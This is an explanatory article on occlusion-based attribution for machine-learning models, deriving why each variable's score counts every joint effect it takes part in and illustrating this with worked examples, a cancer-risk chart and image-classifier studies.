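# Occlusion-based attribution and its repeated crediting of interaction effects

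## What does an occlusion explanation measure?

Occlusion is a method for explaining what a trained machine-learning model does with one input. An analyst covers or deletes one part of the input, runs the model again and measures how much the output changes. Repeating this for every part gives a list of scores, which usually appears as a heatmap over an image or as a bar chart beside a table of values. The method works on any model the analyst can run, because it uses only inputs and outputs. The scores are harder to interpret than to compute, because parts of an input often matter only in combination. Removing any one of those parts then removes the combination's entire effect, so each part is credited with all of it. As a result, the scores can add up to far more than the change in output from removing all the parts together.

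### One output, many variables

Here, a trained model is a function f that takes an input x = (x1, …, xn) and returns a number. It has to be a single number because every score is a difference between two values of f. Many models return several numbers, so the analyst has to pick one. An image classifier, for example, gives a probability for every class, and the analyst might pick the probability of "dog". *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020), a study of 26 explanation methods that remove parts of the input, points out that the same procedure can also explain a model's error on an example or the activity of a unit deep inside a network.

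Attribution gives each part of a single input a number, its attribution score, for how much that part contributed to the output. These parts, called variables here, can be pixels, blocks of pixels, words, passages of text or columns in a table. The model does not determine which to use. An analyst can score the same photograph pixel by pixel or patch by patch, and the two sets of scores are not comparable. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of such methods, therefore include the choice of variable, along with the choice of output, in a checklist of what any attribution study should report.

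### Removing a variable means replacing it

Removing a variable can be difficult because a model may need a value for every input. A network built for images of a fixed size has an input for every pixel, and a risk calculator that uses age will not run without it. The analyst must therefore substitute another value, called the replacement value or baseline. Covert and colleagues catalogue the options in use. Some methods use zeros, some use a neutral default such as grey, and some average the results over many values from the data. A few train a separate model without the variable.

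None of these replacements quite makes a variable absent, since a black pixel, for example, is still an input to the model. At a minimum, though, the original value of a removed variable should no longer affect the output. Covert and colleagues observe that blurring part of an image fails this test, because a large object such as a mountain remains visible.

With a replacement in hand, the analyst can run the model on any selection of the original variables. Let N be the set of all variables and S any subset of it. Then v(S) is the model's output when the variables in S keep their original values and all the others take their replacement values. Two cases matter most. When nothing is missing, v(N) is the ordinary output f(x), and when everything is missing, v(∅) is the output on an input made up entirely of replacements. The gap between them is the total effect:

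total effect = v(N) − v(∅).

An explanation has to account for the difference between the model's output for the input and its output for the baseline. In a medical risk model with a healthy patient as the baseline, the difference is this patient's predicted risk minus the healthy patient's.

The occlusion score of variable i compares the full input with the input that lacks only i:

a_i = v(N) − v(N without i).

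A positive score means that removing i lowers the output, and a negative score means that removing it raises the output. Scoring n variables takes n + 1 runs of the model if each replacement is a single value. The formula does not include the empty input v(∅), so software can produce a complete occlusion chart without computing the total effect or comparing the scores with it.

### Two models with two variables

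In the model f = 3x1 + 2x2, each variable adds to the output separately. For the input (1, 1), the output is 5. Replacing x1 with zero lowers the output to 2, so a_1 = 3. Replacing only x2 with zero lowers it to 3, so a_2 = 2. Replacing both with zero gives 0, so the total effect is 5, which equals the sum of the scores. In this case, it is correct to conclude from the scores that x1 supplied three fifths of the output.

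If the model is instead f = x1x2 and everything else stays the same, the output at (1, 1) is 1. Removing either variable lowers the output to 0, so each variable scores 1. The scores add up to 2, although the output rises by only 1 between the empty input and the full one.

| Quantity | f = 3x1 + 2x2 | f = x1x2 |
|---|---|---|
| v(∅), both replaced | 0 | 0 |
| v({1}), only x1 kept | 3 | 0 |
| v({2}), only x2 kept | 2 | 0 |
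| v({1, 2}), both kept | 5 | 1 |
| Occlusion scores a_1, a_2 | 3, 2 | 1, 1 |
| Sum of the scores | 5 | 2 |
| Total effect | 5 | 1 |

The middle rows of the table show where the two models part ways. In the additive model x1 is worth 3 whether or not x2 is there. In the product model x1 is worth nothing alone and 1 in company. Researchers separate these two kinds of contribution. The independent effect of a variable, d({i}), is what it adds to the output when every other variable is missing:

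d({i}) = v({i}) − v(∅).

The joint effect of two variables is whatever part of the total their independent effects leave unexplained:

d({1, 2}) = v({1, 2}) − v(∅) − d({1}) − d({2}).

In the additive model, the independent effects are 3 and 2 and the joint effect is 0. In the product model, both independent effects are 0 and the joint effect is 1. The definition extends to a group S of any size, where d(S) is the part of the output that appears only when all the variables in S are present. *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (Deng, Zou and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a face-recognition network with a term for eyes, nose and mouth together, which contributes when all three are visible and drops to zero when any one is covered. d(S) is usually called an interaction effect or, in cooperative game theory, a Harsanyi dividend.

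*Higher-Order Feature Attribution* (2025) distinguishes interaction, where the model's response to one input depends on another, from correlation between the inputs. The term "interaction" can mislead because it suggests that the variables themselves are related. Two independent coin flips interact in a model that multiplies them, while a model that only adds two columns has no interaction between them, even if they always rise and fall together.

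The definitions explain the arithmetic of the product model. Removing x1 from the full input takes away the independent effect of x1 and also the joint effect, which cannot exist without it. The same goes for x2. So

a_1 = d({1}) + d({1, 2}) and a_2 = d({2}) + d({1, 2}),

and the sum contains the joint effect twice, where the total effect contains it once. A method whose scores always add up to the total effect has the property called completeness, or efficiency. Sarpong and Commey describe completeness as the nearest thing the field has to a universal target, and their comparison of methods lists occlusion among those that lack it. The size of the failure on a given input is the excess:

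excess = (sum of the occlusion scores) − (total effect).

It is 0 for the additive model and 1 for the product. It can also be negative, because joint effects can be negative. This happens when either of two variables can substitute for the other, so that their combined effect is smaller than the sum of their individual effects.

A third model shows why the scores alone are not enough to detect any of this. Let f = 3x1 + 2x2 + x1x2, again at (1, 1) with zeros as replacements. The output is 6 and the occlusion scores are 4 and 3. The additive model f = 4x1 + 3x2 has the same scores but an output of 7. A reader with only the scores cannot tell which model produced them. Running the model once more, on the empty input, gives the total effect and distinguishes the two models.

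### The counterfactual reading

Each score of 1 in the product model correctly measures the effect of removing one variable. Covert and colleagues connect judging a variable by removing it to two older ideas. Psychologists use the term subtractive counterfactual for judging an event's influence by imagining the situation without it. In philosophy, the same principle is John Stuart Mill's method of difference, which involves comparing two cases that are alike except for one circumstance to see whether the outcome differs. An occlusion score applies this comparison to a model, where the outcome is a number.

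Counterfactuals of this sort need not add up. A fire would not have started without the match or without the oxygen, and both statements are true of the same fire. But saying how much of the fire was due to the match requires a rule for dividing what the match and the oxygen did together. Occlusion has no such rule. The Shapley value, a method from cooperative game theory, does have one, and it gives each variable in the product model one half.

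An analyst could instead start from the empty input and add a single variable, which Covert and colleagues describe as essentially the reverse of occlusion. The resulting score is the independent effect d({i}). In the product model it is 0 for both variables because it omits their joint effect. Occlusion counts that effect twice, so its scores overshoot the total by as much as these fall short of it.

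### Scores that look like shares

A published example suggests that real models are not always close enough to additive to avoid this problem. *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension* (Rago, Palfi and colleagues, 2024) explains the predictions of QCancer, a British algorithm that estimates a patient's risk of cancer. One of its fictitious patients is a 65-year-old woman with a predicted risk of gastro-oesophageal cancer of 31.90%. The replacement values come from a healthy 40-year-old woman. The last column of the table below was calculated by subtracting each score from 31.90.

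| Variable | Patient | Replacement | Occlusion score (points) | Risk after replacement (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty swallowing | yes | no | 30.8 | 1.1 |
| Age | 65 | 40 | 28.7 | 3.2 |
| Indigestion | yes | no | 22.1 | 9.8 |
| Smoking | heavy | none | 17.7 | 14.2 |
| Loss of appetite | yes | no | 11.3 | 20.6 |
| Body mass index | 30.6 | 25 | −2.2 | 34.1 |

The six scores add up to 108.4 percentage points. The patient differs from the healthy woman only on these six variables, so all the others score zero. Because the healthy woman's risk cannot be below zero, the total effect is at most 31.9 points, and the scores exceed it by at least 76.5. The scores for swallowing and age alone add up to nearly twice the patient's whole risk. No additive model could give these numbers. Most of the total in the chart is joint effect, counted once for each variable that takes part in it.

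Every row is still a correct counterfactual about the algorithm. QCancer would return a risk of 1.1% for a patient identical to this one except that she can swallow normally. Treating the symptom would not necessarily cut her actual risk to 1.1%, because the comparison describes the model and doesn't establish what causes cancer. The rows also do not support the conclusion that difficulty swallowing accounts for 30.8 of the 31.9 points and everything else for about one.

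Rago and colleagues came close to testing whether people read the chart that way. They showed explanations to 94 members of the public and 69 medical students, then asked them which of four descriptions gave the meaning of a variable's percentage. The right answer for occlusion was the change in predicted risk when the variable goes to its baseline value. One of the wrong answers was the portion of the predicted risk associated with the variable. A typical participant had roughly a 24% chance of answering correctly among the public and 39% among the students (odds of 0.31 and 0.64), compared with 25% for guessing, even though the page before the question had given the right answer in plain language. The published results separate only right answers from wrong ones, so the number who chose "portion" is unknown. The study does show that many readers of an occlusion explanation cannot identify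 what its numbers mean. Participants also rated occlusion explanations as easier to understand than Shapley-based ones, though there was no evidence that they were any better at recognising the definition for occlusion.

*CoAX* (Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) gives more direct evidence that people add attributions. The researchers had 20 undergraduates think aloud while guessing which of two labels a model would give to, for example, a wine described by five measurements. Everyone who saw signed attribution bars settled on adding up the bars for each label and choosing the label with the larger sum. Some did this roughly, by looking at the biggest bars or counting colours. In a follow-up with 335 online participants, the researchers fitted models of several strategies to people's answers. After they excluded people whose answers looked random, summing was again the only strategy that matched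 the answers of those who saw signed bars.

The evidence is indirect in two respects. The task depended only on which side had the larger sum, so a sum could be far too big and still give the correct answer. The bars also came from SHAP and LIME, whose scores can sensibly be added. SHAP scores are Shapley values, which add up to the total effect, and LIME scores are the coefficients of an additive model fitted around the input. So the participants were using those charts more or less as their designers intended. An occlusion chart has the same signed bars in the same units, and a reader who adds up the bars in the cancer patient's chart gets a contribution of 108 percentage points to a risk of 32%.

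## How do the main occlusion methods compute their scores?

The cancer patient's chart came from the simplest version of occlusion, which gives each variable one fixed replacement. Other versions remove a whole block of pixels at once, or average the model's output over several replacements. All of them compare the model's output for the full input with its output when part of the input is missing. They differ in what they remove, what they replace it with and the scale on which they compare the outputs. Depending on these choices, one explanation can take seven model runs, as the patient's does, or several hundred thousand.

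### One variable and one fixed replacement

The basic procedure is short:

1. Run the model on the original input and store the output, v(N).
2. Replace variable i with its baseline value and leave everything else alone.
3. Run the model again to get v(N without i), and subtract this from v(N) to get a_i.
4. Put the original value of i back, and go on to the next variable.

Occlusion puts each variable back before removing the next, so it measures every variable against the full input. The order of removal therefore makes no difference, but the scores need not add up to the total effect. If the analyst instead left each variable out while removing the next, the successive drops would add up exactly to the total effect, because each comparison would start where the previous one ended. The scores would then depend on the order. In the product model f = x1x2, whichever variable was removed first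 would score 1 and the other would score 0.

For a table with twenty columns, n + 1 is only 21 runs. A photograph 224 pixels wide and high, a common input size for image classifiers, has 50,176 pixels, so scoring each one takes 50,177 runs. The runs are independent, so a computer can process many at once.

### A grey square on a photograph

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, covered blocks of pixels to learn whether an image classifier finds the object in a picture or just uses the surroundings. A classifier could label many boats correctly by recognising water, for example. Captum, a widely used library of explanation methods for PyTorch, cites their article as the original source for occlusion.

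Zeiler and Fergus used a convolutional network, which passes an image through layers of small learned filters. Each filter's responses across the image form a feature map. They trained the network on 1.3 million ImageNet photographs sorted into 1,000 classes. They then covered part of a test photograph with a grey square, ran the network, and repeated this with the square in different positions. For each position they recorded the probability of the correct class, the most probable label, and the total activity in one feature map from the fifth and last convolutional layer. They chose the map that had responded most strongly to the uncovered photograph.

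In a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, covering the dog's face with the square sharply lowered the probability of "Pomeranian", and if the ball was still visible, the network's top label became "tennis ball". In a picture of a car, the strongest feature map responded to text on the bodywork, but the class probability depended most on the wheel. In a third picture, which contained several objects, the strongest map responded to faces, but the classification depended on the dog.

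Zeiler and Fergus concluded that the network locates objects and does not rely only on the broad scene. The three photographs show it locating objects, but not how often it does so. The article omits the size of the square and how far it moved between positions, so readers can't reproduce the maps exactly from the text. The published maps plot the probability that remains with the square at each position, so important places have low values. Later software usually subtracts that probability from the original one, which gives those places high values.

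Zeiler and Fergus recorded feature-map activity to check their method for projecting a map's activity back onto the image. Covering the region that the projection highlighted with the grey square reduced the activity in that map.

In a further experiment, they covered the same part of the face in five photographs of dogs and recorded how the network's internal values changed. They then computed a mismatch score from how often those changes differed in sign between dogs. In the fifth layer, the score was 0.067 for the right eye, 0.069 for the left eye and 0.079 for the nose, compared with 0.107 for randomly placed covers. Covering an eye therefore had a more consistent effect across dogs than covering a random patch. In the seventh layer, the scores were much closer, at about 0.069 for the facial parts and 0.073 for random covers.

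### Averaging over the values a variable could have had

A grey square is itself something a network can respond to. Five years earlier, Marko Robnik-Šikonja and Igor Kononenko had avoided choosing any single replacement, in *Explaining Classifications for Individual Instances* (2008). They asked what the model would predict if the value of one variable were unknown. Few models accept "unknown" as an input, and retraining a model without each variable is expensive, so they simulated the missing value by averaging. Robnik-Šikonja (2018), in *Explanation of Prediction Models with ExplainPrediction*, describes the procedure under the name EXPLAIN. For one variable, the analyst takes these steps:

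1. List the values the variable can have. If it is numerical, cut its range into intervals and take the midpoint of each.
2. Run the model once with each of these values in place, keeping the other variables as they are.
3. Average the outputs, weighting each by how common its value or interval is in the data.
4. Compare the average with the original output.

Suppose a model predicts a 0.90 probability that a loan applicant who owns a home will repay. For the same applicant, it predicts 0.40 if they rent and 0.15 if they live rent-free. In the data, 50% of people own, 30% rent and 20% live rent-free. The weighted average prediction is 0.5 × 0.90 + 0.3 × 0.40 + 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.60, so home ownership has a prediction difference of 0.90 − 0.60 = 0.30.

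In the notation used here, v(N without i) has become a weighted average. The score is therefore a weighted average too:

a_i = Σ p(value) × [f(x) − f(x with that value)],

where the sum runs over all the possible values of variable i. Each bracket is an ordinary occlusion score with a fixed replacement. In the example these scores are 0 for owning, 0.50 for renting and 0.75 for living rent-free. The applicant's actual value is one of those in the average and always contributes zero, which pulls the score down most when that value is common.

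A variable with m possible values needs m runs. Twenty variables with five values each take 101 runs in all, compared with 21 for fixed replacements.

To simulate an unknown value, Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko weighted each possible value by its overall frequency, p(x_i), as if the variable were independent of the others. This approximates the proper weight, which is the value's probability given everything else in the record, p(x_i | the other variables), and is hard to estimate when there are many variables. If a record describes a retired person, the average will therefore include runs in which that person is 25. Sarpong and Commey call the average the marginal value when it uses p(x_i) and the conditional value when it uses p(x_i | the other variables), and note that the two agree only when the variables are independent.

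For the last step, comparing the two outputs, Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko offered three scales: the difference in probability, the difference in information (the logarithm of the probability) and the difference in log-odds, which they called the weight of evidence. The odds are p/(1 − p), so a probability of 0.90 corresponds to odds of 9. In the table, p is the original probability and q the probability after removal.

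| Scale | Formula | From 0.90 to 0.60 | From 0.99 to 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | p − q | 0.30 | 0.09 |
| Information | log2 p − log2 q | 0.58 | 0.14 |
| Log-odds | log2[p/(1 − p)] − log2[q/(1 − q)] | 2.58 | 3.46 |

The first removal scores more than three times as high as the second on the probability scale, but the second scores higher in log-odds, because a small change in probability near certainty is a large change in the odds. The choice of scale can therefore reverse the ranking, so a prediction difference reported without its scale is incomplete.

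### Sampling a window from its surroundings

In *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions* (2017), Zintgraf, Cohen and colleagues adapted prediction difference to images. They removed square windows because they expected a neural network to be fairly robust to the loss of one pixel. They also objected to treating a pixel as independent of the rest of the picture. An earlier version, *A New Method to Visualize Deep Neural Networks* (2016), gives the example of a red pixel in a clear blue sky. The neighbouring pixels make it very unlikely, even though overall colour frequencies would allow it.

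Their algorithm therefore draws the replacement from what the surroundings make plausible:

1. Place a window of k × k pixels on the image, inside a larger square of l × l pixels.
2. Draw new contents for the window from a statistical model of such squares, given the pixels around the window.
3. Run the classifier on the altered image. Repeat this and the previous step several times and average the class probabilities.
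4. Subtract the log-odds of that average from the log-odds of the original prediction.
5. Add the difference to a running total for every pixel in the window, then move the window by one pixel and start again.
6. At the end, divide each pixel's total by the number of windows that covered it.

A small correction keeps probabilities away from 0 and 1, where the log-odds would be infinite. The standard settings were k = 10 and l = 14. Each window used ten samples because more made no significant difference. The statistical model was a multivariate normal distribution, which the 2016 version fitted to about 25,000 ImageNet patches.

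With these settings, a 224-pixel image has 215 × 215 = 46,225 window positions and needs more than 460,000 runs of the classifier. On a graphics processor, one image took an average of 20 minutes with the AlexNet classifier, 30 with GoogLeNet and 70 with VGG. The 2016 version, which used twenty samples, took half an hour, one hour and five hours respectively.

Because the last step averages over windows, a pixel's score is the average effect of removing each window that contains it, not the effect of removing the pixel alone. A pixel well inside the image belongs to 100 windows. When Zintgraf and colleagues shrank the window to a single pixel, they were surprised to find a measurable effect on AlexNet's prediction, though the signs of the scores were hard to interpret. Larger windows gave smoother, more readable maps, but very large ones made the maps blurry.

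The researchers compared marginal with conditional sampling by explaining GoogLeNet's correct classifications of an ostrich and a saxophone. The marginal version filled each window with the same part of other photographs, and the conditional version used the normal distribution. The conditional maps concentrated more closely on the object. The marginal maps gave high scores to pixels that were easy to predict from their neighbours, most visibly on the saxophone. The researchers found the same tendency throughout their experiments and used conditional sampling for their remaining results.

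The comparison was visual and did not measure which map better described the network. The design also explains part of the outcome. If a pixel's surroundings determine its value, the sampled replacement will resemble the original, and removing the pixel will change little. A region therefore gets a high conditional score only if it matters to the classifier and is hard to predict from its surroundings. Whether a predictable region should score low depends on what the analyst wants to know, because the network may rely heavily on those pixels even if neighbouring pixels could have supplied the same information.

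They also varied the output they explained. A classifier's last step converts raw class scores into probabilities that add up to 1, so one class's probability can fall because another class's score has risen, as with the Pomeranian and the tennis ball. For an elephant photograph, the three top-scoring classes were all types of elephant. Their maps looked alike when the researchers explained the raw scores, but the maps for the probabilities differed and showed that the classifier used the ears to tell the types apart.

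A medical demonstration used brain scans from 100 patients with HIV and 70 healthy people. The classifier, a logistic regression, had 69.3% accuracy. One explanation took about half an hour with k = 3 and l = 7. The maps were less scattered than a plot of the model's weights, the usual display in neuroscience. Smoothing probably accounts for some of this. Logistic regression is additive in log-odds, so with fixed replacements each window's score would be a sum of weights times changes in value, and averaging overlapping windows would smooth those sums. The researchers did not claim that the result was medically valid.

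### Occlusion in current software and research

Most current tools follow Zeiler and Fergus and use a fixed replacement. Captum fills the window with zeros by default and moves it one step at a time, averaging the scores where windows overlap. The Xplique library, according to DEEL-AI, also fills with zeros but uses 3-pixel squares that do not overlap. Many image models subtract the average colour from their inputs, so zero then stands for that average rather than black. XAITK's *SlidingWindowStack* uses 50-pixel squares and moves them by 20 pixels. CRAN (2025), the main repository for R, archived the package for the 2008 method on 13 June 2025 because its maintainers had not corrected reported issues.

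The stride, which is the distance the window moves at each step, largely determines how much computation is needed. For an image of side L, a window of side w and a stride of s, the code in Captum places (L − w)/s + 1 windows along each side, rounding the fraction up. In a typical case, *Explainable ensemble transfer learning for skin lesion classification with multi-method explainability validation* uses 224-pixel photographs, a 28-pixel grey square and a stride of 14, which gives 15 positions along each side, or 225 covered images. The table compares this with other settings for an image of the same size, and each total includes the run on the original image.

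| Removed at a time | Stride (pixels) | Samples per position | Model runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 × 28 square | 28 | 1 | 65 |
| 28 × 28 square | 14 | 1 | 226 |
| 28 × 28 square | 1 | 1 | 38,810 |
| Single pixel | 1 | 1 | 50,177 |
| 10 × 10 window, as in Zintgraf and colleagues | 1 | 10 | 462,251 |

Much of the current use of occlusion is in medical imaging, where the settings vary widely. *Multi-modal deep learning and explainable AI for predicting multiple dementia-related neuropathologies* moved a cube of 3 × 3 × 3 voxels (three-dimensional pixels) across brain scans without overlap and averaged the maps of 100 people. *Explainable artificial intelligence-based classification of asthma and COPD* used a cube of 32 × 32 × 32 voxels with 75% overlap on lung scans, which removes over a thousand times as many voxels at each step. *Mammo-AGE*, which estimates a woman's age from mammograms, combines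 four sizes of black square, from 32 to 256 pixels, in one map. Its scores measure the increase in the model's error instead of the change in its output, so computing them requires the woman's true age.

The review *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) describes occlusion as common in research on tissue images. It warns that large masks can remove several features together, while small ones give noisy and unstable scores. Masks filled with a solid colour also produce textures that no real tissue has, which can mislead.

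The replacement can differ from what its name suggests. *Growing a Neural Network in Breadth, Depth, and Time* (2026) adds slight random noise to the pixels in a 5 × 5 window and then clips their values to the range from 0 to 1. Most of the change comes from the clipping. Because zero is the average colour, clipping sets pixels darker than average to that colour and leaves many brighter ones almost unchanged. The original values of those brighter pixels can still influence the output, so the window is only partly removed.

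For one figure, the same researchers shifted their maps to remove negative values and rescaled each map to add up to 1. *Deep Learning Discrimination of Colorectal Cancer using Retinal Fundus Photographs* rescaled the scores to run from 0 to 1. Rescaling makes maps easier to compare by eye, but it discards the units. A map rescaled to add up to 1 looks like a division of the output into shares, whatever the original scores added up to, and readers can no longer compare the original sum with the total effect.

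Occlusion can require many classifier runs on very large images. Danese, Lombardi and Di Noia (2026), in *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels*, explained a tumour classifier on microscope slides of up to 5.5 billion pixels. Covering the largest slide in 224-pixel squares would take roughly 110,000 runs. Their occlusion baseline used only 50 on the slide they timed, enough for a seven-by-seven grid of very large squares. It finished in 0.6 seconds, but across the tumour slides it scored 0.625 at distinguishing tumour from nearby tissue, where guessing scores about 0.5 and a perfect map scores 1. Their method removes large squares first, subdivides only those whose removal matters, and then estimates the remaining regions from random masks. It scored 0.949 with a median of 176 runs. The search can miss a region whose evidence also appears elsewhere on the slide, because removing either copy alone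 may change little.

Single-variable occlusion remains practical on tables, where n is usually small. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues, 2026) tests three widely used methods on 32 datasets, namely LIME, Kernel SHAP and single-variable occlusion, under the name feature ablation. *A Comparative Study of Importance Attribution to Columns in Deep Learning* (Levi-Yosefi, Agmon and colleagues, 2026) applies occlusion to databases of several linked tables. Each test replaces one column with shuffled values, the column's average or noise, and measures the average absolute change in the predictions. This takes one pass over the evaluation data per column, plus the original pass. Taking absolute values keeps increases and decreases from cancelling out, but it hides the direction of the effect. EXPLAIN keeps the direction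 by adding up positive and negative scores separately.

Levi-Yosefi and colleagues compared these scores with two approximations of the Shapley value. The methods often produced similar rankings and distributions of importance, and agreed more closely for models that predict a number than for models that predict a class. The researchers suggest that the column-by-column method, which needs less computation, can often replace the Shapley approximations. This is useful for deciding which columns to inspect, but the scores are not interchangeable as amounts. In the product model, the two methods agree on rankings and proportions, but only the Shapley values add up to the total effect.

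## Why does every variable in a group receive the whole joint effect?

The product model f = x1x2 has one joint effect, and both variables receive all of it. A table with twenty columns has more than a million groups of two or more variables, any of which might have its own joint effect. A variable's occlusion score is still the sum of the effects of every group it belongs to, each counted in full. Once d(S) is defined for groups of any size, the proof is a single subtraction.

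### The joint effect of a larger group

For two variables, the joint effect was whatever the independent effects left unexplained. For a larger group S, the analyst also has to subtract the joint effects of the smaller groups inside it:

d(S) = v(S) − v(∅) − (the sum of d(T) over all smaller, non-empty groups T inside S).

The calculation runs upwards, from single variables to pairs to groups of three. Substituting the smaller definitions into the larger ones leaves only model outputs, with alternating signs:

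d(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) v(T),

where |S| is the number of variables in S, and the sum runs over every subset T of S, including S itself and the empty set. For three variables this gives

d({1, 2, 3}) = v({1, 2, 3}) − v({1, 2}) − v({1, 3}) − v({2, 3}) + v({1}) + v({2}) + v({3}) − v(∅).

The signs alternate to correct for double subtraction, following the inclusion-exclusion principle. Both v({1, 2}) and v({1, 3}) contain the independent effect of variable 1, so subtracting both removes that effect twice, and adding v({1}) restores it once.

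The economist John Harsanyi introduced these quantities into game theory, where the variables are players and v(S) is what a coalition S can earn. *The Weighted Möbius Score* (Jiang and Steinert-Threlkeld, 2023) describes a coalition's dividend as the surplus that none of its sub-coalitions can account for.

Moving terms across the first definition gives the property that the rest of the argument depends on:

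v(S) = v(∅) + (the sum of d(T) over all non-empty groups T inside S, including S).

This holds for every S. When S is the full set N, it becomes

total effect = v(N) − v(∅) = Σ d(S),

with the sum over all non-empty groups. So the effects of the groups, each counted once, add up exactly to the change in output that an explanation has to account for.

No other way of splitting v has this property for every S, as Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues note in *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* (2025), citing a 1964 result by the mathematician Gian-Carlo Rota. The joint effects are therefore fixed once an analyst has chosen the model, the input and the replacement values. The analyst cannot remove the repeated crediting by choosing different values of d(S) and still rebuild every output.

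*Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Symbolic Concepts* (2023) considers a function that adds an amount c to the output only if every variable in a group T is present. This function acts like a switch, with d(T) = c and d equal to zero for every other group. Any v is a baseline output plus a sum of such switches, one for each group, some of which add a negative amount.

### One subtraction

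With every variable present, all the switches are on. Replacing variable i turns off each switch that needs i and leaves the others as they were:

v(N) = v(∅) + Σ d(S), over all non-empty S,

v(N without i) = v(∅) + Σ d(S), over all non-empty S that do not contain i.

The occlusion score is the difference between these two lines:

a_i = Σ d(S), over all S that contain i.

The joint effect d(S) requires every variable in the group S, so removing any one of them removes the whole effect from the output. The subtraction therefore credits that variable with all of d(S), without dividing it by the size of the group.

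It remains to add up the scores. A group of |S| variables appears in |S| different scores, so

a_1 + … + a_n = Σ |S| d(S).

Subtracting the total effect, which contains each d(S) once, leaves

excess = Σ (|S| − 1) d(S).

Independent effects add nothing to the excess, because |S| − 1 is zero for a single variable. The excess includes the joint effect of two variables once and the joint effect of ten variables nine times.

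Every line of the derivation is an equality. It requires only that v has a value for each group, so it applies to a neural network, a decision tree, a lookup table or a commercial service whose workings are secret. It uses no derivatives and does not assume that the model is smooth. It also applies when the variables are non-overlapping patches of an image.

Several research traditions have their own names for the result. Fumagalli and colleagues call the sum of d(S) over all groups containing i the "full effect" of i, prove the formula for it, and classify single-variable occlusion and prediction difference as full effects. Jiang and Steinert-Threlkeld identify the same sum with the "total indirect effect" in causal mediation analysis, which studies how much of a treatment's effect passes through a given intermediate variable. The corresponding "pure indirect effect" is d({i}) alone. *Aumann-SHAP*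 (2026), which explains the change in output between two inputs, calls each d(S) a pot and divides it among the members of S, whereas occlusion credits every member with the whole pot.

When no joint effect is negative, a Venn diagram can show the arithmetic. Each variable i has a region with area a_i. The part inside the regions of all the variables in S and no others has area d(S), and the whole diagram has an area equal to the total effect. Adding up the areas of the regions counts three times any part where exactly three regions overlap.

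By this formula, each occlusion score in a model with twenty variables is the sum of 524,288 separate effects, one for each group that contains the variable. The score doesn't show the size of the individual effects. Occlusion takes little compute because the analyst gets the sum from one extra run of the model. Separating the effects generally requires the output for every possible selection of variables, or 1,048,576 runs.

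### A book, a desk and a lamp

Deng and colleagues illustrate the rule with an imaginary classifier that recognises a study room from the objects in it:

f = 3 × book + 2 × desk × lamp × book.

Each variable is 1 if the object is present and 0 if it is missing. A book contributes 3 by itself, and the three objects together contribute another 2. Suppose all three are present, and zero is the replacement value. There are eight possible selections of objects:

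| Objects kept, S | v(S) | d(S) |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | – |
| book | 3 | 3 |
| desk | 0 | 0 |
| lamp | 0 | 0 |
| book, desk | 3 | 0 |
| book, lamp | 3 | 0 |
| desk, lamp | 0 | 0 |
| book, desk, lamp | 5 | 2 |

The last entry follows from the formula for three variables: 5 − 3 − 3 − 0 + 3 + 0 + 0 − 0 = 2. The book alone produces the full output of 3 for the book and desk, so none of that output is a joint effect.

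Removing the book takes the output from 5 to 0, so the book scores 5. Removing the desk takes it from 5 to 3, so the desk scores 2, and the lamp scores 2 for the same reason. The general formula gives the same scores, because the book has an independent effect of 3 plus the joint effect of 2, while the desk and the lamp have only the joint effect. The scores add up to 9, which exceeds the total effect of 5 by (3 − 1) × 2 = 4, because the joint effect is counted three times instead of once.

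Occlusion puts each object back before removing the next one. This restores the joint effect, so the model can lose the same 2 points three times.

### A logical rule with unknown values

The study room has a single joint effect and a fixed replacement value. An example from the 2008 article by Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko, who introduced prediction difference, has effects in groups of several sizes. Its variables A1, A2 and A3 each take the value 0 or 1, and the model is a logical rule:

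C = A1 and (A2 equals A3).

The output is 1 if A1 is 1 and the other two variables are equal, and 0 otherwise, so it is 1 for the record (1, 0, 0). When a variable is missing, the method averages the output over that variable's possible values. Here the variables are independent, and each is equally likely to be 0 or 1.

With nothing known, A1 is 1 half the time and the other two match half the time, so the average, v(∅), is 1/4. Knowing that A1 is 1 raises the average to 1/2. Knowing only A2 leaves it at 1/4, because an unknown A3 matches A2 half the time whether A2 is 0 or 1. The same is true of knowing only A3. Knowing both A2 and A3 shows that they match and raises the average to 1/2. Knowing A1 and one of the others also gives 1/2, the same as knowing A1 alone.

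Applying the definition to these averages leaves three effects, each of size 1/4. The table shows where occlusion puts them.

| Group S | d(S) | Credited to A1 | Credited to A2 | Credited to A3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {A1} | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| {A2, A3} | 1/4 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| {A1, A2, A3} | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Sum | 3/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

A direct calculation confirms the scores. If any one value becomes unknown while the other two stay as they are, the rule returns 1 half the time and 0 half the time, so the average output falls from 1 to 1/2. The three scores add up to 3/2, twice the total effect of 3/4. Of the 3/4 excess, the pair contributes 1 × 1/4 and the group of three contributes 2 × 1/4.

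Occlusion gives A1 and A2 the same score of 1/2, but the scores are made up of different effects. Half of A1's score is an independent effect, since A1 contributes 1/4 when nothing else about the record is known. All of A2's score comes from joint effects, because A2 contributes nothing until A3 is also known.

A1 has an independent effect even though the rule returns 1 only when A2 and A3 match. The averaged replacements for A2 and A3 match half the time, so A1 can still affect the output when the other two are missing. A joint effect therefore depends on both the model and the replacement values, and a variable's effect "alone" always means its effect with everything else replaced.

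The identity for a_i still holds after averaging over replacement values, because it holds for each set of values and the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. Fumagalli and colleagues prove the result for fixed replacements, for values drawn from the overall data and for values drawn to fit the remaining variables. The equality is exact in all three cases, but the meaning of d(S) differs slightly. When the replacements depend on the remaining variables, the joint effects also reflect correlation in the data. For example, the researchers show that a model that adds two correlated variables has no joint effect with fixed replacements, but generally has one when the method infers a missing variable from the remaining one.

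### Working back from the scores

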